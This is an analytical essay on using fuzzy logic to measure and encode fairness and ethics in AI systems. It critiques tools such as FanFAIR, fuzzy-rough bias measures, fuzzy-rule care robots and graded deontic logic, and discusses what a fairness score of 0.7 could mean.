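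Osaka Metropolitan University's *Fair decisions, clear reasons* (2026) announces the group's latest study, published in *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*. The researchers judged every candidate model by both accuracy and fairness during training, whereas earlier studies mostly checked fairness afterwards. They used four data sets, on income, credit risk, reoffending within two years, and whether people make a bank deposit after a marketing campaign. The first author, Takeru Konishi, said that the models "achieved accuracy and fairness that exceeded other models", though the announcement does not give the margin.

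The method produces a range of classifiers rather than one. Suppose the first has an accuracy of 0.85 and a disparity of 0.20, the second 0.83 and 0.05, and the third 0.80 and 0.10. The second rules out the third because it is better on both measures. Choosing between the first and the second means deciding whether two more percentage points of accuracy justify 15 more points of disparity.

This would be a natural point to involve stakeholders. They could compare finished programs and their consequences, which is easier than assigning a truth value to "a member of the group is encountered". Such comparisons would also address a weakness of the threshold studies, where participants could demand a low disparity without giving anything up. The announcement does not describe consulting stakeholders in this way.

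These classifiers use fuzzy logic to describe applicants, with terms such as "low savings". Fairness is an ordinary statistic that the search is designed to improve. Success with this method is therefore evidence for fuzzy rules as readable classifiers, but it provides little evidence about whether fairness itself should have a degree of truth.

### Six features and one score

FanFAIR is a program that rates a data set before anyone trains a model on it. Its developers, Gallese et al. (2025), designed it mainly for health data. To avoid arbitrary cut-offs, they grade six features:

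| Feature | What it measures | Who supplies it | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | How evenly the outcomes are divided | The program | 212 malignant, 357 benign |
| Numerosity | Rows per column, up to a maximum of 10 | The program | 10 |
| Unevenness | Share of outliers, with 10% or more as the worst value | The program | "Very low" |
| Incompleteness | Share of missing values | The program | Very low |
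| Compliance | How many of five legal and ethical criteria the data meet | The user | 4 |
| Quality | An expert's overall opinion | The user | 70% |

Each feature has two membership functions, which give the degree to which its value counts as "low" and as "high". For balance, both functions are straight lines. A balance of 0 is fully low, a balance of 1 is fully high, and a balance of 0.65 is high to degree 0.65 and low to degree 0.35.

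Twelve rules then connect the features with fairness, two for each feature. For balance, the rules are "if balance is high, fairness is high" and "if balance is low, fairness is low". High fairness counts as 100 and low fairness as 0. The final score is the average of these values, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. Turning graded results into one number in this way is called defuzzification.

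For each feature, the degrees of "low" and "high" always add up to 1, so the twelve weights always add up to 6. The score is therefore 100 times the average degree to which the six features have their good values. With these rules, fuzzy logic adds readable labels, but a spreadsheet could calculate the same score.

Gallese et al. tested the program on two public data sets. The breast cancer data scored 70 per cent, which they consider rather suitable for research. The second data set has 195 voice recordings from 31 people, 23 of whom have Parkinson's disease, and it scored 65 per cent.

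The first score, for the breast cancer data, is hard to reproduce. If all membership functions are straight lines over the full range, the data score about 0.83 for balance, 1 for numerosity, 0.8 for compliance, 0.7 for quality and close to 1 for incompleteness. Their unevenness is very low, so it should also score close to 1, which would make the average 89 per cent. The average falls to 72 per cent, near the published score, only if unevenness is given its worst value.

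The method for finding outliers may be responsible. The user must state what proportion of the data are outliers, and the method then marks that proportion. The software library that FanFAIR uses sets the proportion to 10 per cent by default, which is also where FanFAIR's scale for unevenness ends. Gallese et al. report that 10 per cent of the Parkinson's data are outliers and that this lowered the score, but that figure may well come from the default setting rather than from anything about the patients.

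Another problem with the Parkinson's data, which the developers point out, is that the program counts 195 recordings even though many come from the same people. With one row per person, the numerosity would fall from 8.9 to 1.4 and the score would drop by about 12 points.

### What the score leaves out

FanFAIR measures balance across outcomes, not across groups of people. If a company hired all 100 applicants from group A and none of the 100 from group B, half of the outcomes would be positive and the balance would be perfect. None of the four automatic features depends on gender, race or age. Gallese et al. describe this as being "agnostic about the sensitive attribute" and plan to add checks that would require users to name the sensitive features and their possible values. At present, the score is closer to a rating of data quality than of fairness between groups.

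The score accounts for discrimination only under compliance, where the user answers yes or no for data protection, copyright, medical law, non-discrimination and ethics. Each answer is worth a thirtieth of the total, or 3.3 points. A data set that failed all five criteria could still score 83 per cent, and extra rows could offset a breach of non-discrimination law. This conflicts with the developers' view that training on illegally obtained data is clearly unethical.

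The conflict comes from averaging, which lets strong features compensate for weak ones. If a fuzzy "and" joined the six requirements, complete failure on compliance would reduce the score to 0 under any t-norm. The same rule would be too harsh for some features, since a data set with nine rows per column still has some value. A better design would keep legal compliance as a separate condition and average only the features that can reasonably compensate for one another.

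The answers about compliance also depend on guesswork. Gallese et al. found no information about patients' consent in the breast cancer data and assumed that the hospital had handled consent. For the Parkinson's data, they marked ethics as a failure because they could not find out how the data were collected, but assumed that data protection was in order because the research had a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. A lawyer who treated missing documents as a failure would have given the same data lower scores. Readers cannot see this choice in the final percentage, although the program's report shows the six features separately.

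FanFAIR is the only system here designed for users to supply values that enter the formula. Gallese et al. name four stakeholder groups: the doctors who collect the data, the experts who check compliance, the AI experts who use the data, and the patients. In the two tests, the developers entered the values themselves. Even when the system is used as intended, patients don't enter any values. Consulting the people affected is one of several principles covered by a single yes-or-no answer on ethics.

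The developers also fixed the rules and gave every feature the same weight. But they say stakeholders should interpret and discuss the scores, and quote David Robinson's warning that "quantification can act as a moral anesthetic". Stakeholders could have more influence if they chose the weights, or decided which failures good scores on other features can't offset.

### Counting borderline cases

In *A fuzzy-rough uncertainty measure to discover bias encoded explicitly or implicitly*, Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri (2021) look for bias by removing a protected feature, such as gender, from the data. If people with different outcomes then become harder to tell apart, the feature was helping to separate them, which the paper treats as a sign of bias. The method needs no trained model.

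It uses fuzzy-rough sets, which describe a class by two approximations. A person belongs to the lower approximation to the degree that everyone similar to them is in the class, and to the upper approximation to the degree that someone similar to them is. The difference between the two is the boundary, which contains the borderline cases.

The main results use the Łukasiewicz "if ... then". With this choice and two outcomes, a person's degree of membership in the boundary equals their similarity to the most similar person with the opposite outcome. For example, an applicant who got a loan is a borderline case if a nearly identical applicant did not get one.

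Suppose a man who got a loan and a woman who did not have the same records apart from gender, and their similarity is 0.6. Both then belong to the boundary to degree 0.6. If we delete gender, their records are identical and both degrees rise to 1. Fuzzy-rough uncertainty compares these increases with the original degrees:

uncertainty = √(sum of squared increases) / √(sum of squared original degrees)

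For these two people it is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If deleting gender changed nobody's closest match, it would be 0.

Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri found that the choice of t-norm did not affect the measure but the choice of "if ... then" did. Both results follow from the definitions. The t-norm combines a similarity with membership in a class, which is always 0 or 1, so every t-norm gives the same answer. The lower approximation depends on the strong negation of a similarity. In Gödel and Product logic, this negation is 0 whenever the similarity is above 0, so everyone in a class belongs wholly to its boundary, however much they differ from people outside it.

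On the German Credit data, the uncertainty was 0.224 for gender and 0.107 for age. Two existing measures of individual fairness changed by at most 0.003 when either feature was removed. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri conclude that those measures missed the bias and that gender encodes more bias than age.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the measure is affected by any feature that makes records differ. If the man and the woman had differed only in a recorded coin toss, deleting the coin toss would also have given 0.67. Shuffling the gender column and repeating the calculation would show how large a value arises by chance.

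The comparison with age is also doubtful. A difference in gender counts as the largest possible difference in a feature, while a ten-year age gap counts for much less, so deleting gender tends to change the similarities more. Having a registered telephone scored 0.22, almost the same as gender, and the type of checking account scored highest, at 0.39. That score alone isn't enough to call the checking account biased, so interpreting the scores depends on a prior judgement about which features should matter.

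Low values can also mislead, because deleting gender changes little if other features carry the same information, even though the bias remains. Nápoles and Koutsoviti Koumeri therefore also check how strongly each protected feature is associated with the others. In the German data, gender is most closely associated with housing (0.23) and length of employment (0.22). The two researchers leave experts to decide how to respond to each combination of uncertainty and association.

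The later group version adds up the changes separately for each group and treats the difference between the totals as bias. Koutsoviti-Koumeri, Napoles Ruiz and Vanhoof (2026), in *Quantifying Group Fairness with Fuzzy-Rough Sets in Pattern Classification Problems*, tested it on Adult and three synthetic data sets. On Adult, it showed more disparity between white and black people than between men and women, whereas the standard measures showed the opposite. The new measure may have found something that the others miss, but it differs from them in measuring borderline cases. Its result is therefore no reason to consider the very large gap between men's and women's incomes in Adult less serious.

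Both versions rely on experts to name the protected features, and no stakeholder supplied a degree of truth. But stakeholders could usefully help define the similarity function. Whether two loan applicants are alike depends on how much their savings, jobs and debts should count, and people who have applied for loans may have clear views about that. They could compare pairs of applicants and say how similar each pair is for the purpose of getting a loan. Researchers could then base the weight of each difference on those answers instead of on how the data happen to be coded.

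## Can fuzzy rules carry ethical requirements into a machine's decisions?

Fuzzy rules can also guide what a machine does. Someone writes an ethical requirement as "if ... then" rules with vague terms, such as "if the patient is highly distressed, call a nurse", and the machine works out how far each rule applies before it acts. Much of this work concerns care robots, which have to respect people's privacy and wishes as well as keep them safe. The usual procedure has five steps:

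1. The machine takes measurements, such as a heart rate of 160 beats per minute.
2. Membership functions turn each measurement into degrees of truth. A rate of 160 might be "medium" to degree 0.74 and "high" to degree 0.26.
3. Each rule applies to the degree that its conditions are true, which is usually the smallest of their truth values.
4. Defuzzification combines the rules' conclusions into one number, often an average weighted by how strongly each rule applies.
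5. The machine compares this number with a cut-off and acts.

FanFAIR, the program that rates data sets, stops after the fourth step. A robot also needs the fifth, which turns a graded result into a decision.

### The robot and the curtains

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies this procedure to a SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule. Townsend and colleagues introduced such rules in 2022 to state in ordinary language how a machine should behave. In the example, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and tell the user why. If the user is highly distressed, it should open them anyway.

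Because a chain of "unless" clauses is ambiguous, Assadi and Inverardi rewrite the rule:

- If the user is dressed, open the curtains.
- Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them.
- Otherwise, open them.

The order of priority is now clear, but the explanation to the user has disappeared, and that was arguably the empathetic part.

Users decide for themselves what counts as dressed. They rate each kind of garment from 0 to 1 and set a threshold, which is 0.8 in the example:

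| Garment | Rating |
|---|---|
| Dress | 1 |
| Nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Trousers or skirt | 0.5 |
| T-shirt or other top | 0.4 |
| Socks, hat, belt or tie | 0.1 |
| Jewellery, watch or sunglasses | 0 |

A user in a T-shirt and trousers has a total of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the user is dressed. Assadi and Inverardi call the ratings possibilities, which they distinguish from probabilities. People can give sensible ratings because they know which clothes they would be willing to be seen in.

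The algorithm for adding up the ratings counts equal ratings only once, so a second pair of socks doesn't raise the total. But if a user rates tops and trousers at 0.45 each, the total is 0.45 instead of 0.9, and a fully clothed person counts as undressed. The algorithm can also count a user with nothing on below the waist as dressed, because a T-shirt at 0.4 and a sweatshirt at 0.45 add up to 0.85. Assadi and Inverardi also give a formula that avoids both mistakes by taking the highest rating within each kind of garment and adding those ratings together.

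The printed algorithm has another bug, which affects a user wearing a T-shirt and trousers. It makes one pass for each garment, but it uses an extra pass to discard a rating it has already added. The first pass adds 0.5 for the trousers, the second discards that 0.5, and the loop ends before it reaches the T-shirt, so the user counts as undressed. Putting on a watch, which has a rating of 0, allows a third pass, and the user then counts as dressed. Discarding each rating as soon as it is added would fix this.

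Even with correct totals, the robot makes little use of the grades. It converts the clothing total to a yes or no before applying the rule, so 0.79 has the same effect as 0. It also converts distress to a yes or no, with a cut-off of 0.6. The robot never compares how undressed someone is with how distressed they are, although Assadi and Inverardi describe their method as dynamically balancing privacy against the user's wishes and health.

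Suppose one user has a clothing total of 0.75 and a distress score of 0.59, and another is naked, with a clothing total of 0 and a distress score of 0.61. The robot leaves the curtains closed for the first and opens them for the second. A graded rule that opened them whenever distress exceeded one minus the clothing total would reverse both decisions, because 0.59 is more than 0.25 and 0.61 is less than 1. Residents might not prefer this rule, but it would at least use the information they supplied.

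### Scoring distress

The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each has three levels, and each rule assigns a combination of levels to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The score is the weighted average of these values. A usable set of rules needs exactly one conclusion for each of the 81 possible combinations. Assadi and Inverardi mention up to 243 rules, which counts each combination three times, once for each possible conclusion.

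In their example the score is 0.635, which they interpret as high distress because they say "high" dominates above 0.6. But if only medium and high rules apply, a weighted average of 0.635 means the medium rules have 55 per cent of the weight. The score passes 0.6 as soon as the high rules have more than a third. A low cut-off may well be right, but it determines when distress outweighs privacy, and here the designers chose it rather than the user.

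The membership functions also contain ethical choices. For a 40-year-old, any heart rate from 90 to 153 is wholly "medium". These limits are 50 and 85 per cent of 180, the range health advice commonly recommends during exercise. A resident sitting in a bedroom with a heart rate of 150 may be in serious trouble, yet the robot would treat that reading as unremarkable.

### A patient who refuses medicine

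Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, put the risk of harm at the centre. One set of fuzzy rules estimates the risk, and another uses it to choose an action. In their medical case, a competent adult refuses a medicine, and a care robot has to decide whether to accept the refusal. The inputs are the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The rules give these levels of risk:

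| Severity | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| High | Medium | High | High |

At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately. Each rule also has a certainty factor that expresses confidence in it. The robot multiplies this factor by the smallest truth value among the rule's conditions to get the truth value of the conclusion. For example, if "severity is high" has a truth value of 0.9, "mental condition is bad" has 0.8 and the rule's certainty factor is 0.9, then "risk is high" has a truth value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

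Dyoub and Lisi check the rules by converting them into a Petri net, a diagram with a circle for each statement and a bar for each rule. Arrows run from a rule's conditions to its bar and on to its conclusion. One marks the circles of the statements that hold at the start. A rule whose conditions all have marks can then "fire" and mark its conclusion. By following every possible sequence, a computer can find four kinds of fault:

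- gaps, such as a condition that no rule or input can establish
- contradictions, where the same facts lead to a statement and its negation
- circles, where rules lead back to their own starting point
- redundant rules.

The medical rules had none of these faults, but they were still wrong for some patients. Dyoub and Lisi compared them with a reference model for domain experts, which also considered the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The original robot would accept every refusal when the risk is low. By the experts' standard, it should try again later if the long-term consequences are medium or high.

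After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical tests. The first required "risk is high" to exceed 0.7 for the patient above, and the model passed with a value of 0.72. The second concerned a patient with medium severity (0.9), a good mental condition (0.8) and medium long-term consequences (0.8). The experts' standard required "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but the result was 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that their model still contains errors.

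The fault lies in the reference model. By this stage the robot had that model's rules and certainty factors, so the experts' rules were failing their own test. The calculation also omits the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8. Including it would reduce the result to 0.51. Even if every condition were wholly true, two rules in a row with a certainty of 0.8 could give no more than 0.64, so no patient could pass. People who supply numbers for rules and outcomes separately can easily contradict themselves, and running the rules on test cases is a good way to find the contradictions.

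Neither kind of check addresses the example's main ethical weakness. The dilemma sets the patient's health against the right to refuse treatment, but the rules measure only physical harm. A worse mental condition never makes the robot less insistent, and nothing records how much pressure the patient has already faced.

An earlier version of the risk rules contains a different error that the four structural checks would miss. That version, in Dyoub and Lisi's 2024 paper *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, has five levels for each input. For a severely ill patient, the risk is "very high" if the mental condition is average, but only "high" if it is bad. The rules contain no gap, contradiction or circle here, yet the risk falls as the patient's mental condition worsens. A computer could find such cases by checking that the risk never falls when either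 input gets worse.

Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi (2025), in *ff4ERA*, address the missing right to refuse by scoring several risks separately, including violations of autonomy and loss of trust. Each score combines a risk's level with its importance and certainty, both judged by experts. When they varied the inputs, the experts' weights and certainty factors affected the scores most. They regard this as confirmation that the design works as intended. It also makes the choice of experts critical, since a panel of doctors and a panel of patients could produce very different scores for the same situation.

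### Obligations that come in degrees

The robots' rules grade facts, such as how distressed a person is. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, raises the further possibility of grading the obligations. Dellunde and Godo (2008), in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, keep each obligation either true or false but grade how strongly it takes priority. Their basic formula is

r → NΦ

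where Φ is a norm, NΦ is the graded statement that Φ has priority, and r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Since a fuzzy conditional is wholly true whenever its conclusion is at least as true as its condition, the formula says that the priority of Φ is at least r.

Dellunde and Godo's example is a company whose premium customers are entitled to a discount, while customers with special orders must not get one. John is a premium customer with a special order, so ordinary deontic logic produces a contradiction. If the rule about special orders has the higher priority, the contradiction holds only to the degree of the premium-customer rule's priority. Conclusions above that degree can still be drawn, so John gets no discount.

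The curtain rule fits this pattern. Suppose "open the curtains on request" has priority 0.6, "keep them closed if the user is undressed" has 0.8, and "open them if the user is highly distressed" has 0.9. If an undressed user is calm, the second norm overrides the first, but if that user is highly distressed, the third overrides the second. Only the order of the numbers matters because this part of the system uses Gödel logic, so stakeholders would just have to rank the norms.

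One drawback of the method is that a conflict cancels every norm whose priority is at or below the conflict's degree, including unrelated norms. If "knock before entering" had priority 0.5, a conflict about the curtains at degree 0.6 would also release the robot from having to knock. A practical system would have to let each conflict cancel only the norms involved in it.

Other logicians grade the obligation itself. Ausín and Peña (2012), in *Soft Deontic Logic*, reject the assumption that nothing lies between absolute truth and complete falsity. Fermüller (2025), in *A Logical Framework for Graded Deontic Reasoning*, argues that the duties to be polite, to tell the truth and to spare the lives of innocent children should not all get the same degree of truth. Dellunde and Godo's system would instead treat all three duties as holding completely and differing only in importance. That approach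 works less well for another of Fermüller's examples, "the richer one is, the more one should donate to charity", where the obligation seems to grow with the person's wealth. Fermüller (2024), in *Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics*, calls the field's literature "still very sparse".

### Whether anyone has validated such a system

Assadi and Inverardi write that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored". The partial systems they list, including simulated drones and programs for internet-connected devices, mostly assess risks or represent ethical concepts. They offer their own method to help fill the gap, but they illustrate it with an imagined user and omit the arithmetic behind the distress score. Dyoub and Lisi's 2025 work also supports the statement, since they had programmed only the risk module and their full decision model failed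 one of its two tests.

A month after Assadi and Inverardi's paper, *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) extended the medical model and broadened its validation. It replaces the single reference model with one for each stakeholder, which has its own expected actions, priorities among ethical principles, and tolerance for deviations. The system is valid if, in every situation, it matches at least one stakeholder's model closely enough.

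This standard is too easy to meet. If the patient is modeled as always expecting the robot to accept a refusal, and the doctor as always expecting it to insist, either action will match one of them. The robot could even side with the patient on Monday and the doctor on Tuesday in identical circumstances. Adding stakeholders makes the standard even easier to meet. The formula for comparing actions is also too lenient, because a system that recommends every action to degree 1 gets a perfect score against any stakeholder who expects just one of them. The separate test of priorities among principles might rule out such a system, but it doesn't cover actions.

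So nobody has yet validated a complete system in this line of work. A small trial of the curtain rule would be feasible. Residents could rate their clothes, then say whether they would want the curtains open in each of a few dozen described situations. Researchers could use half of the answers to set the cut-offs and the other half to check how often the robot would have done what the residents wanted.

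## What does it mean to call a system fair to degree 0.7?

The care robots used two kinds of number between 0 and 1. A garment's rating measured how dressed it made someone, while a rule's certainty factor measured how confident an expert was in the rule. A number about fairness can likewise measure either how fair a system is or how confident someone is in a claim about its fairness.

Suppose a program selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 35 of 100 from group B. Calling it "fair to degree 0.7" could mean at least four things:

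| Reading | How the number could be 0.7 | What would change only this number |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of truth | A manager who knows the code and the results considers the program a borderline case, and rates "the program is fair" as true to degree 0.7. | The manager starts using "fair" more strictly. |
| Confidence | An auditor calls a program fair only if it never uses an applicant's group. The auditor hasn't seen the code and is 70 per cent sure that the program passes. | The auditor reads the code. |
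| Share of people | Seven of the ten people on a panel say that the program is fair. | One panel member has a change of mind. |
| Rescaled measurement | The ratio of the selection rates is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. | An analyst reports one minus the difference between the rates, which is 0.85. |

If the auditor reads the code and finds that it ignores group membership, the auditor's confidence rises to 1. The other three numbers stay at 0.7, because the manager already knew this, the panel hasn't heard about it, and the program still selects the same people.

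More evidence would help the auditor, but it wouldn't help the manager, who has all the facts and still finds the case borderline.

### Confidence and truth need different rules

Suppose an auditor is 50 per cent sure that a program is fair to women and 50 per cent sure that it is fair to older applicants. These two numbers don't determine how sure the auditor should be that it is fair to both. If the program must be either fair to both groups or unfair to both, because the same flaw would harm both, the answer is 50 per cent. If the company has fixed the program for exactly one of the groups, and the auditor doesn't know which, the answer is 0 per cent. If the two questions are unrelated, it is 25 per cent.

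Elkan (1994) points out in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* that if two statements have probabilities x and y, the probability that both are true can be anything from max(x + y − 1, 0) to min(x, y). The lower limit is the Łukasiewicz "and", the upper limit is the Gödel "and", and the Product "and" is correct when the statements are independent. So if the truth values are really confidences, choosing a logic means assuming something about how the statements are related. Asking stakeholders whether "a kernel of truth always remains" won't settle whether that assumption is correct, because that is a factual question.

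Dubois and Prade (2001), in *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, blame a long-running dispute in AI on confusing degrees of belief with degrees of truth. Degrees of truth are usually compositional, or truth-functional, meaning that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, but degrees of belief cannot be. Someone whose confidence in X is 0.5 should also have confidence 0.5 in "not X". Their confidence should be 0.5 in "X and X" but 0 in "X and not X". Both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5, so no function of the two numbers can give both answers.

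In a comment published alongside Elkan's article, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagined a plane crash after which nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived. If "John Doe is alive" and "John Doe is dead" both have the value 0.5, taking the minimum also gives 0.5 to "John Doe is both dead and alive". John Doe is either alive or dead, and the absurd result comes from using a truth value to represent ignorance about which.

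Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets replied in the same issue that fuzzy logic is for properties that come in degrees, such as being tall, even when all the facts are known. For incomplete knowledge they recommend possibility theory, which assigns a possibility from 0 to 1 to each state the world might be in. A statement is as possible as the most possible state in which it is true, and it is certain to the degree that its negation is impossible.

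An auditor who knows nothing about the code would assign a possibility of 1 to both "the code uses the applicant's group" and "the code doesn't use it", and so a certainty of 0 to each. If reading some of the code lowers the possibility that it uses the group to 0.3, the certainty that it doesn't rises to 0.7. This is another meaning of 0.7, and unlike a probability, it can distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. Possibility isn't fully compositional either, since two opposite statements can both be entirely possible while their conjunction is impossible.

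Elkan doubted that degrees of truth are always distinct from uncertainty. He suggested that the degree to which "1.80 metres is tall" is true might be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall. On this reading, a program is fair to degree 0.7 if 70% of stakeholders would call it fair.

But the share of people who accept two claims together isn't determined by the shares who accept each one, either. If seven of ten people say a program is fair to women, and seven of the same ten say it is fair to older applicants, anywhere from four to seven of them may accept both claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "voting semantics" that restores a fixed rule by assuming that each person has a constant level of scepticism. The seven least sceptical people would then accept both claims, so the minimum of the two shares would be the correct answer. Stakeholders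 in a hiring system are unlikely to fit this assumption, because a young woman and an older man may doubt different claims without one being more sceptical than the other.

### What "stakeholder beliefs" are

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos call the same numbers both truth values and beliefs, and they describe fuzzy logic as generalising probabilities. Their formula for bias can take all of these kinds of number. In it, e may be a stakeholder's rating or may be calculated from selection rates, and in their worked example s is the probability of meeting a member of the group.

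They also suggest that p-values could measure discrimination. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. A small p-value is therefore evidence for a difference, so e would have to be one minus the p-value. Even then, e would measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the gap, so with a million applicants, a trivial gap could have a discrimination value close to 1.

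Combining different kinds of number sometimes makes sense. If the system in the worked example discriminates to degree 0.19 against every member of the group and against no one else, its worst-case bias in Product logic, 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095, is the average degree of discrimination per person. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz results have no such simple interpretation.

However, these numbers don't follow the rules of ordinary probability under product logic. Joining "the system encounters a member of the group" to itself with "and" gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but repeating a statement doesn't make it less probable.

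The most sensible interpretation is that a stakeholder's belief is about a degree of truth. Someone may think that "the groups are treated differently" is true to degree 0.4 and be 90 per cent sure of that judgement. Only the 0.4 belongs in the formula. To obtain it, researchers would have to describe each case fully, ask people to treat the description as certain, and record any remaining doubts separately. The hiring questionnaire leaves out who was qualified, so a rating of 0.4 could mean either mild discrimination or a suspicion of severe discrimination.

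### The case for degrees of truth

Suppose a program selects 60 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and each program in a series after it selects one fewer person from group B than the last. A single applicant seems unlikely to make the difference between a fair program and an unfair one. Yet after 60 steps, the program selects nobody from group B. This is a version of the sorites paradox, in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads to an absurd conclusion, in this case that the final program is fair.

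Fuzzy logic offers one solution to this paradox. Suppose the truth value of "this program is fair" starts at 1 and falls by 1/60 from each program to the next. In Łukasiewicz logic, "if this program is fair, so is the next" then always has a truth value of 59/60, or about 0.98. We find each of these conditionals convincing because it is almost true, but the small losses add up, and the last program is not fair at all.

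Smith (2008) argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that an accurate theory of vagueness must include degrees of truth. Williams (2011), reviewing the book in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains that on this view a word is vague if applying it to two very similar things always gives statements that are very similar in respect of truth.

Under Krasanakis and Papadopoulos's definition of fairness, strong negation makes the slightest bias count as complete unfairness in Gödel and Product logic. Anyone who wants degrees of truth because "fair" has no sharp boundary therefore has a reason to use Łukasiewicz logic or replace strong negation.

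### Can one rule for "and" be enough?

If "and" is interpreted as the minimum and "not" as weak negation, "the program is fair and not fair" can be true to degree 0.5. Many philosophers consider such a contradiction plainly false. Łukasiewicz logic avoids this problem because it always gives the contradiction the value 0.

A harder problem comes from logical relations between borderline cases, which Fine (1975) called penumbral connections in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. Suppose programs A and B make identical decisions, and both are fair to degree 0.5. "A is fair and B is not" should be plainly false, because one can't be fair if the other is unfair. For the same reason, "A is fair and B is fair" should be exactly as true as "A is fair".

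| | A is fair and B is not | A is fair and B is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gödel (weak negation) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product (weak negation) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |

No fixed rule can match the first row, because both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5 and a fixed rule would give them the same value. The same argument showed that confidence can't be compositional, so it may also be a problem for degrees of truth.

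Defenders of fuzzy logic can reply that it has two kinds of "and", since every logic in this family offers the minimum as well as the t-norm. In Łukasiewicz logic, we could use the t-norm for the first statement and the minimum for the second, and get both expected values. But the truth values don't indicate which "and" to use. Whoever writes the definition has to know how the statements are connected, and stakeholders who supply only numbers don't provide that information.

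A betting game that Robin Giles published in 1974 helps to explain the Łukasiewicz result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, a player who asserts a simple statement pays a dollar if it fails a test. A statement with a 0.3 risk of failing has a truth value of 0.7. A player who has to defend two such statements expects to lose 0.6 dollars, regardless of how the statements are related. The Łukasiewicz "and" is one minus this expected loss, or 0.4. The total loss cannot exceed one dollar, so the value is never negative. For two programs that are each fair to degree 0.5, the expected loss is a full dollar, so the conjunction gets 0.

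Dorothy Edgington's *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997) keeps the degrees but drops the fixed rules for combining them. Her degrees, which she calls verities, combine like probabilities even though they don't express uncertainty. The verity of "X and Y" is the verity of X multiplied by the verity Y would have if X counted as true. If program A counted as fair, the identical program B would have to count as fair too. So the verity of "A is fair and B is fair" is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and that of "A is fair and B is not" is 0.5 × 0 = 0, as expected.

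This approach would be easy to use for worst-case bias. The formula would still be s × e, as in Product logic, but e would now be how true it is that the system treats the groups differently, supposing that it encounters a member of the group. However, this value may not be reusable in another definition. Evaluating any possible combination of three statements could require seven numbers instead of three.

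### Elkan's collapse

Elkan tried to prove that a standard version of fuzzy logic allows only two truth values. His argument combines Zadeh's rules for "and", "or" and "not" (the minimum, the maximum and one minus the value) with the assumption that logically equivalent statements have the same value.

In classical logic, "if A then B" can be written as "not (A and not B)" or as "B, or (not A and not B)". Fuzzy logic can give these two equivalent forms different values. In an example from a University of Edinburgh teaching note, A is 1/4 and B is 1/3, so the first form has the value 3/4 and the second has 2/3.

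If A is wholly false, the first version is 1 whatever the value b of B, while the second is the larger of b and 1 − b. These are equal only if b is 0 or 1, so every statement would have to be wholly true or wholly false.

The mathematics is correct, but fuzzy logicians reject that assumption. Dubois, Prade and Smets point out that the second version tacitly relies on "B or not B", which is wholly true in classical logic but has a value of only 0.5 here when b is 0.5. George Klir and Bo Yuan object that it is unreasonable to add classical requirements to a system and then complain that the system has become classical. *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) revisits the argument with simpler proofs.

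The argument doesn't affect Krasanakis and Papadopoulos's framework, because Basic Logic doesn't treat the two versions as equivalent. It still matters to anyone who writes definitions of fairness, because rearranging a formula by the rules of classical logic can change a system's score. Each rearrangement therefore needs a proof in the fuzzy logic.

Rejecting Elkan's theorem doesn't show that fuzzy logic is right for vague words. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk dismisses the supposed paradox but says that fuzzy logicians still need to give a positive argument for using fuzzy logic this way.

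Fuzzy logic's success in engineering doesn't provide that argument. Elkan observed that nearly all successful applications in 1994 were controllers, such as those in camcorders and car transmissions. He attributed their success to short lists of rules with numbers that engineers could adjust until the device worked well. A fairness formula is harder to adjust this way because it produces no steady picture or smooth gear change to show that the numbers are right. The nearest substitute would be stakeholders' verdicts on complete cases, if researchers collected them separately from the truth values.

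### Why 0.7 and not 0.68?

Even people who accept degrees of truth may wonder what makes one exact number correct. Rosanna Keefe raises this objection in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000). In *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness*, Marra (2013) asks what could make a coat red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. The problem is worse for "fair", because instruments can measure a coat's colour but not a system's fairness.

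Using a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the difficulty. If we say that the program's fairness is between 0.6 and 0.8, someone can ask why the range doesn't start at 0.59. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes the same regress, in which borderline cases have borderline cases of their own. For example, twilight is the borderline between day and night, and it is unclear exactly when twilight begins.

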